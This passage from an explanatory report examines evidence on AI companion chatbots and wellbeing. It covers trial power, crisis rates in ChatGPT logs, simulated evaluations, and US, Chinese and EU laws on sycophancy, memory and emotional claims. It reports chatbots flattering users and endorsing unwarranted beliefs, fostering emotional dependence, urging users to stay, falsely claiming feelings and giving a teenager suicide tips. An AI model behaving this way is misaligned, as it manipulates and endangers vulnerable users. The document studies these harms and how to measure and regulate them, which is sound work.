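Only the comparison in the first row tests a design setting. A university with money to help lonely students should look at the comparison with a fellow student, if it could realistically pair students with each other.

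A control activity can also have effects of its own. The *New York Times* word games in the Replika trial matched the time, typing and novelty of using an app. After one week and again after two, the Replika group said they wanted company or someone to talk to more than the word-game group did (1.95 against 1.46 out of 5 after one week). By the end of the trial, the groups did not clearly differ. Replika may have made people want company, or the puzzles may have distracted the word-game group from wanting it.

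The Replika trial was also small, with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other. It had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect was about *d* = 0.45 or larger. Detecting a small effect of 0.2 with the same probability would take about 390 people per group. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out effects as large as any found in the sycophancy trials.

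Asking users whether a companion helped them cannot replace a comparison, because their answers may not match other measures. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with friends and family (a strong correlation, 0.71 at the end of the study). But they scored no better or worse on a separate 18-question scale of social health.

### Harms too rare for a trial

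Even a well-designed trial is likely to miss a harm that affects one person in a thousand. Suppose 2,000 people use a chatbot for a month and none has a psychotic episode. The chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰, where *p* is the true risk. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.15%, so the trial cannot rule out a risk of that size at the usual 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives the same figure.

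Showing that a setting increases the risk is much harder, because some people would have had an episode anyway. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ is the risk in one group and *p*₂ the risk in the other. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a setting doubles a risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, *n* is about 23,500. Even then, researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

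The MIT and OpenAI trial had about 327 people using each version. At a risk of 0.1%, each group would have contained about a third of a case on average. If a larger trial lost people at the same rate, researchers would have to recruit about 61,000 people per group to finish with 23,500. Paying $100 to everyone who finished, as the MIT and OpenAI trial did, would cost $4.7 million for two groups.

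The largest companies could easily find 47,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so 47,000 would be about one in 19,000. But Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and consent to any experiment on emotional wellbeing, particularly one designed to detect harm.

### How often crises appear in chats

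A company can search its logs for rare events instead of waiting for them to occur in a trial. OpenAI published estimated rates for ChatGPT in October 2025, which The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* report. The last column below applies those rates to 900 million users, assuming the rates have not changed.

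| Sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

Signs of emotional reliance appear in as many users as signs of suicidal intent, but signs of suicidal intent appear in more messages. The two groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice.

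The weekly figures could correspond to very different yearly ones. If the same people show emotional reliance every week, the share over a year is still 0.15%, which would suggest a lasting problem for a small number of people. If a completely new group does so each week, the yearly share is 7.8%, which would suggest a brief problem that many people go through. The figures OpenAI released do not distinguish between these cases.

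How dependence is defined affects the estimate even more. In the UK trial of warmth, 23% of participants fitted the dependency profile, about 150 times OpenAI's figure for emotional reliance. The trial counted people whose sadness about stopping rose while their ratings fell, whereas OpenAI looked for conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to be replacing real-world support. Someone can become slightly sadder about losing a chatbot without writing anything that its maker would flag.

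Small labelling errors can also have a large effect on estimates of rare conditions. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 0.16% of users, more than twice the true rate, and about six in ten flags would be false alarms. OpenAI's software may be more accurate, but the published rate is hard to interpret without the software's error rates.

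These rates also don't show that ChatGPT caused any crisis, because among so many users, some would be suicidal in any given week even if they didn't use it. To learn whether a setting makes crises more likely, a company would need to randomly assign users to different versions and compare the rates, using the same software to label both groups' conversations.

### What platform logs can and cannot show

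In OpenAI's earlier study with MIT, Phang and colleagues examined how emotional use of ChatGPT is spread across people. They had a language model label more than 3 million conversations for 25 signs of it, such as seeking support or using pet names. They focused on people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's live speech feature, on at least one day. About 6,000 of them wrote mostly in English.

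Most of the 6,000 users showed each sign rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A random sample of a few hundred users might include almost none of these few people. Logs are better than trials for finding them because a company can search every user's conversations.

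The researchers also followed heavy users over time. For most, emotional signs stayed level or became less common, while a small group showed them more and more often. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot was responsible, because ChatGPT did not record most of what they needed to know about its users, such as whether someone had just lost a job or a partner.

They checked the labels against a survey. Among about 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of affection and support-seeking. This is some evidence that the labels reflect how people see the chatbot, but not that they reflect wellbeing. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones, so many of the voice mode's keenest users may never have seen the survey.

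Long conversations were also more likely to be wrongly marked as emotional, because the software in the trial marked a whole conversation if it labelled even one message emotional. If each message had a 1% chance of being mislabelled, a 10-message conversation would have about a 10% chance of a false mark and a 100-message conversation about 63%. Heavy users could look more emotional partly because they write more, so the researchers also ran an analysis that adjusted for length.

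Outsiders without access to logs can use public posts. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" and compared their posts in the year before and after they joined Replika forums. They matched them with similar people from forums about voice assistants, and with others from forums about films and cute animals. Their estimate subtracts the change in the comparison group:

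effect = (after − before, Replika users) − (after − before, comparison group)

After joining, Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more feeling, but their language also showed more grief, loneliness and suicidal thinking. The study subtracts the comparison group's change from theirs to remove anything that affected both groups, such as a change in how people use Reddit. This works only if the groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. That may not hold, because people often look for a companion when their lives are getting worse. One user in the study, for example, had been losing friends and asked the forum whether Replika could help.

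The timing is also uncertain because Yuan and colleagues used each person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date, and that post could come months after the person began using the app. Joining the forum also gave people a sympathetic place to write about loneliness. Some may have joined to protest when Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, which could account for part of the grief. These results justify further investigation, but they are weaker evidence of harm than a trial would provide.

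### Simulated users and automated judges

Developers can test a chatbot before release by having one model play a distressed user and another grade the chatbot's replies. These tests are quick and put nobody at risk, so they can cover situations too dangerous to create in a trial. They show how the chatbot behaves, but because the user is simulated, they can't measure effects on wellbeing, such as lost contact with friends or a change in mood a month later.

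OpenAI tests its models in a similar way, by scoring replies to difficult messages. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of GPT-5 dated seven weeks apart. The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the score for mental health from 0.273 to 0.926. If each score is the share of acceptable replies, failures on emotional reliance fell by 95%. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic.

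Other measures of the same work show smaller improvements. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Experts who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer unsatisfactory responses, according to The Star. These figures are compatible because they are based on different messages and different earlier models. They all suggest better replies, but none measures how much better users felt.

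A chatbot that scores well on a test can also do worse in longer chats. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where the company's safeguards need strengthening. People in delusional spirals had often talked to a chatbot for weeks, so a test that grades single replies would miss the conditions in which the worst known cases developed.

The evidence on automated judges is mixed. Automated labels in the study of delusional chat logs matched the human majority about 78% of the time. That is good enough to describe common behaviour, but with more than a fifth of labels wrong, errors would far outnumber real cases of a sign that appears in 0.15% of conversations. The two models that judged different ways of using memories agreed on only 55% of pairs.

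Simulations are most convincing when researchers check them against people, as the UK team did for warmth. To do the same for wellbeing, researchers could test several versions of a chatbot in simulation, then give the same versions to real users for some months. If the versions that did worst in simulation also left people worst off, developers would have grounds to use the simulation as an early warning. Without such a check, a wellbeing benchmark measures only whether experts or other models rate a chatbot's replies as good for people.

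### Missing people and outdated models

The people most at risk are often missing from trials. Ethics committees may ask researchers to exclude anyone who is suicidal or psychotic, and people in crisis are unlikely to fill in daily questionnaires. Guingrich and Graziano did include people with mental health conditions and planned to compare vulnerable participants with the rest. But the Replika group had 78 people, so the smaller of the two subgroups could have at most 39, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

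Trials also tend to last only two to four weeks. That is long enough to see whether people like a chatbot, and perhaps whether they start to miss it, but probably too short for someone to drift away from friends, stop seeing a therapist or organise their life around a chatbot. Researchers could contact participants again after a year, but by then many in every group would have used other chatbots, making the groups harder to compare.

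Companies replace models faster than researchers can publish, and longer trials make this problem worse. The student trial used GPT-4o mini and appeared in 2026, long after newer models had surpassed it. A four-week trial that began with the August version of GPT-5 would barely have finished before the October version came out, with a very different score for emotional reliance. Results about a setting should stay relevant longer than results about a product, if researchers measure the setting's strength and later models respond to it similarly.

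A chatbot built for a study may also be a poor stand-in for a companion someone has known for years. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 people who already had companions, then had 110 of them talk to a plain "Study Bot" once a week for four weeks. At first, people rated Study Bot differently from their own companion, but by the third week the two sets of ratings were closer.

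This is encouraging for researchers who cannot get access to commercial apps. It may also mean that people carry their expectations from one chatbot to the next, in which case someone who has never had a companion might react differently. Similar ratings do not guarantee similar effects on wellbeing, because losing Study Bot would hurt people much less than losing a companion they had confided in for years.

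### A trial for people at higher risk

Researchers could study vulnerable users ethically by changing a companion's design settings only in ways that make them safer than those users' current ones. Sycophancy is a good candidate because the companion could endorse fewer unwarranted beliefs while keeping its warmth, memory and personality. A trial would recruit adults who already talk to a companion every day and who have few close friends or moderate symptoms of depression. Anyone in immediate danger or with current psychosis would get help from a clinician instead of joining.

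The researchers would randomly assign half of the participants to keep the ordinary version and half to a less sycophantic one, introduced gradually over a month so that the companion did not seem to change suddenly. Everyone would know in advance that their companion might disagree with them more. Before the study began, human raters would check that the two versions differed in sycophancy but were equally warm. If the company had to update the model, it would update both versions on the same day.

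Both groups would have the same protections. Participants would agree to let software flag signs of crisis and to let a clinician read the flagged messages and call them. An independent board would review the results every month and could stop the trial if either group was doing clearly worse. Participants could return to the ordinary version at any time, and the researchers would keep following them and count them in the group they were randomly assigned to. The researchers would treat time spent with the companion as an outcome and would not adjust for it.

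The main outcome would be the share of people whose depression, anxiety or loneliness had noticeably worsened after six months, as judged by interviewers who did not know which version each person had. Choosing people at higher risk makes the trial feasible. If 10% of those with the ordinary version got worse, detecting a fall to 5% would take about 430 people per group, so recruiting 600 per group would allow for more than a quarter dropping out. Detecting a fall to 8% would take about 3,200 per group, so several companies would probably need to run the same trial.

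Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes would still be too rare to compare. Even if none occurred among 430 people, the true risk could be as high as 0.7% over the six months. Before starting, the team could agree with other researchers on how to define these events, so that they could later combine cases from many trials.

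## Limits that laws and companies place on these settings

The first American laws on companion chatbots required companies to remind users that they were talking to software and to respond when someone mentioned suicide, but did not regulate the settings discussed here. Newer laws in New York and California restrict flattery, memory and claims of emotion, mainly for minors, while China's rules protect adults as well. The strictest American limits therefore apply to minors, for whom there is the least evidence, since nearly all the trials described so far tested adults.

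| Law | Whom it protects | In force | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | All users | 5 November 2025 | Reminders, crisis response |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | January 2026 | Disclosure, reminders, crisis response |
| China's interim measures | All users, with extra duties for minors and the elderly | 15 July 2026 | Design, reminders, crisis response |
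| New York's law for minors | Under-18s, and adults whose age the company has not checked | 1 January 2027 | Design |
| California's Adam's Law | Under-18s, and everyone at companies that do not check ages | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Design, time limits, crisis response, audits |

By mid-2026, twelve American states had passed companion chatbot laws, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect in January 2027, bar companies from using reward loops and simulated abandonment on minors. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) notes that no American statute bans inducing dependence in adults. The Federal Trade Commission questioned seven companies about companion chatbots in September 2025, but almost a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

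The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The Act does not mention sycophancy or chatbot memory, so a regulator that wanted to restrict either under these bans would have to prove that it was manipulative or exploitative and likely to cause significant harm.

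### Reminders and crisis help

New York's companion law requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours after that. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of California's SB 243, requires three-hour reminders only for users the company knows are minors. Companies must notify other users only if a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier draft would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The final law includes neither requirement.

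In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores defends the reminders. He argues that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that an interruption can stop some of them from becoming attached.

The evidence so far gives this argument little support. Users of the Soulmate app grieved when it closed even though they knew their chatbot was not a person. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, supportive replies swayed people about as much whether they thought an AI or a human had written them. A reminder might help users who have begun to believe that their chatbot is conscious, but neither state's notice has to mention consciousness or feelings.

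Most people would also rarely see the three-hour reminder. Even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than half an hour a day. Someone in a delusional spiral might see it often, but they can know that a chatbot is software without realising that it is flattering them. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, users were safer if they knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but none of the laws in the table requires a warning about this.

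Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report how many referrals they made. The count will be hard to interpret, since it could rise if more users are in danger or if the software gets better at detecting them.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and replaces them with stricter ones. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a copy of the law's text, gives no separate date for the deletion, so under California's usual rule the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. California appears to require neither set of duties during the six months between those dates.

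### Sycophancy

New York's law for minors restricts sycophancy most directly. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) makes it unlawful to give minors a chatbot with features that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The bill as introduced, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), covered only sycophancy that took priority over the user's safety. Legislators removed that condition, which makes the ban much wider, but did not define sycophancy.

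Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures" against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". If a teenager complained about her sister, the rule could cover a chatbot replying "You are an excellent judge of people", but probably not "You are right to cut her off", because that is agreement rather than praise. The rule would also not cover one-sided facts, which hardened political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. A company could therefore comply and still leave a teenager with a distorted view of a quarrel.

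China's measures prohibit "excessively catering to users" of any age, inducing emotional dependence and damaging users' real relationships, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). These effects are close to the harms that researchers have looked for. But the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in social satisfaction too small for an inspector to detect in one user's chats.

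A regulator could make any of these rules enforceable by publishing test conversations and a maximum rate of unwarranted agreement. New York's attorney general, for example, has the power to issue regulations. The test would also need to score how well the chatbot acknowledges feelings. Models told to put accuracy first have become cold and dismissive, so a company could otherwise pass the test with a chatbot that is unpleasant to an upset teenager.

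### Memory

New York's two laws treat memory in opposite ways. Under the 2025 law, memory helps determine which products are covered. The text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines a companion as a system that retains information to personalise conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue on personal matters. A chatbot that retained no information might therefore be exempt from the duty to respond to suicidal users. The definition in California's SB 243 does not depend on memory, which makes it slightly broader, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

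New York's law for minors limits chatbot memory by barring the use of what a minor disclosed about their health, wellbeing or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. For example, a chatbot could not bring up a teenager's earlier comment that their sister had started working nights. The law has no exception for safety, so read literally, a chatbot also could not use the fact that a teenager had described a suicide plan the night before.

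Adam's Law requires companies to turn off a chatbot's memory of a child's earlier conversations by default, and only a parent can turn it on, through a linked account. Companies may still use information needed to protect the child or apply the child's preferences. For users aged 16 and 17, memory can be on by default if the company adds effective safeguards, such as preventing memory from reinforcing earlier conversations on risky topics.

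The safeguards for older teenagers fit the evidence better than a complete ban on memory. Memory had no detectable effect on adults' wellbeing in the UK trial, and developers can partly fix the one-sided notes that make a chatbot more sycophantic. A ban would prevent those notes entirely and make it harder for a chatbot to build a profile of a susceptible user over time, but teenagers would also lose useful reminders. No trial has compared the two approaches in this age group.

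China's measures give users the right to copy and delete their interaction data, including chat histories, and prohibit companies from training models on sensitive personal information in that data without separate consent. They do not limit what a companion remembers. Deletion helps only if it is complete, and in the audit by Jarin and colleagues it was still incomplete after two days for both ChatGPT and Replika.

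### Emotional expressiveness and personalisation

Both new American laws restrict relationship-seeking, and a chatbot that told a minor "I've been thinking about you all day" would break both. New York bars chatbots from suggesting to minors that they are human, are alive or have human emotions, from implying a personal relationship and from making emotional appeals. California's prohibitions include expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support and discouraging breaks.

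Ordinary sympathy is harder to classify. "That really stings" is probably safe because it describes the user's situation, but "I'm so sorry" might suggest that the chatbot has feelings, so a cautious company could remove it for users in New York.

The UK trial doesn't show whether these bans would reduce dependence. Its steering vector changed friendly wording, humour and claims of emotion together, so the results don't show which of them made people sadder about stopping. If the friendly tone was responsible, a chatbot that never claimed a feeling could produce much the same effect. Honesty is a stronger reason to ban false claims of emotion, since relationship-seeking behaviour strengthened people's belief that AI systems are conscious.

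China bans virtual partners and relatives for minors and requires parental consent before under-14s use other humanlike services. It also requires companions to let users of any age leave when they ask, which rules out the appeals to stay that several American apps use.

These rules also limit one kind of personalisation, the choice of character. For minors, New York's law rules out human characters and any that claim a professional relationship with the user or a position of authority. According to a Beijing Daily investigation cited by Just Security, Maoxiang's mode for minors in China offers only four characters: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper. New York's wording might prohibit some of these. None of the laws specifically restricts how a chatbot adapts to a user's personality or writing style within a conversation.

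### Limits that companies set themselves

Adults in the United States depend mostly on companies' own policies. At least for adult users, no American law requires the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. The company chooses the test and the passing score, and can change either.

Age limits are more concrete. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025. ChatGPT may place users it judges to be under 18 in a version designed to reduce their exposure to romantic role-play and other content, and may alert linked parents if a user is in acute distress. Maoxiang turns on its mode for minors if a user says they are under age. Otherwise, under its July 2026 privacy policy, the user or a guardian chooses whether to turn it on.

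Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI backed Adam's Law, named after a Californian teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The law limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day across one company's companion chatbots, unless a parent changes these limits. A child who reaches the limit can still switch to another company's chatbot.

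### Objections and enforcement

Industry groups object most often to vague wording. Sepe (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, argued that the "vague and subjective definitions" in New York's bill would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that the bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools. The final law exempts chatbots for research and technical assistance, but only if they cannot discuss anything else, so a general assistant that also helps with homework would not be exempt.

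Supporters of broad rules can fairly reply that a law limited to companion apps would miss much of the use it was meant to address. Survey evidence shows that far more British adults had used general-purpose AI than companion apps. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also finds no meaningful policy distinction between companion apps and general chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from the technology and design features such as sycophancy.

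New York legislators removed some of the bill's most awkward provisions, including a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me". California legislators narrowed the definition of harm. The version quoted in CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) covered psychological harm that was "severe or reasonably foreseeable", while the final law requires it to be both. The law also measures this harm by the effect on "a reasonable child". A company could use that standard to leave children with unusual vulnerabilities out of its risk assessment, although they may be most at risk.

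Another concern is that restrictions will take support away from people who benefit from it. Just Security cites a study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those users found it helpful. Finding advice helpful doesn't show that their health improved, but it suggests that many would miss the advice. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill because he wanted protections that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

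Adults could lose support too. New York lets companies offer the restricted features only to people they have confirmed are adults, and a user's own statement of age is not enough. On 1 January, an adult who refuses an age check could find that their companion no longer mentions anything personal from earlier sessions. Governor Hochul signed the law only nine weeks before that date, which leaves companies little time to make the change gradually. The law does require companies to offer a choice of age checks, including one that either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

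Enforcement also varies. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation of the law for minors. If a court counted each flattering message separately, a thousand messages could cost a company $25 million. The original bill let injured users sue, but the final law does not. Adam's Law lets children sue over actual harm, although emotional harm must amount to serious distress. It also requires independent audits from 2029, but companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, probably including many makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

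China's maximum fine is about $30,000, which is trivial for a company the size of ByteDance, Doubao's owner. The power to suspend a service gives Chinese regulators more leverage, and app stores can refuse to list a service that has not filed a safety assessment. The largest companies removed custom characters around the deadline, but smaller apps kept running, so users could move to a less supervised product.

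The required safety assessment covers hours of use and responses to crises but has no separate category for emotional dependence, the problem the measures were meant to address. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on regulating these services more precisely, also criticise the measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose adding mental state. That could protect a distressed adult whom age-based rules miss, but companies would have to infer users' mental health from their conversations. They would then hold information that a chatbot trained on ratings could use to target those users.
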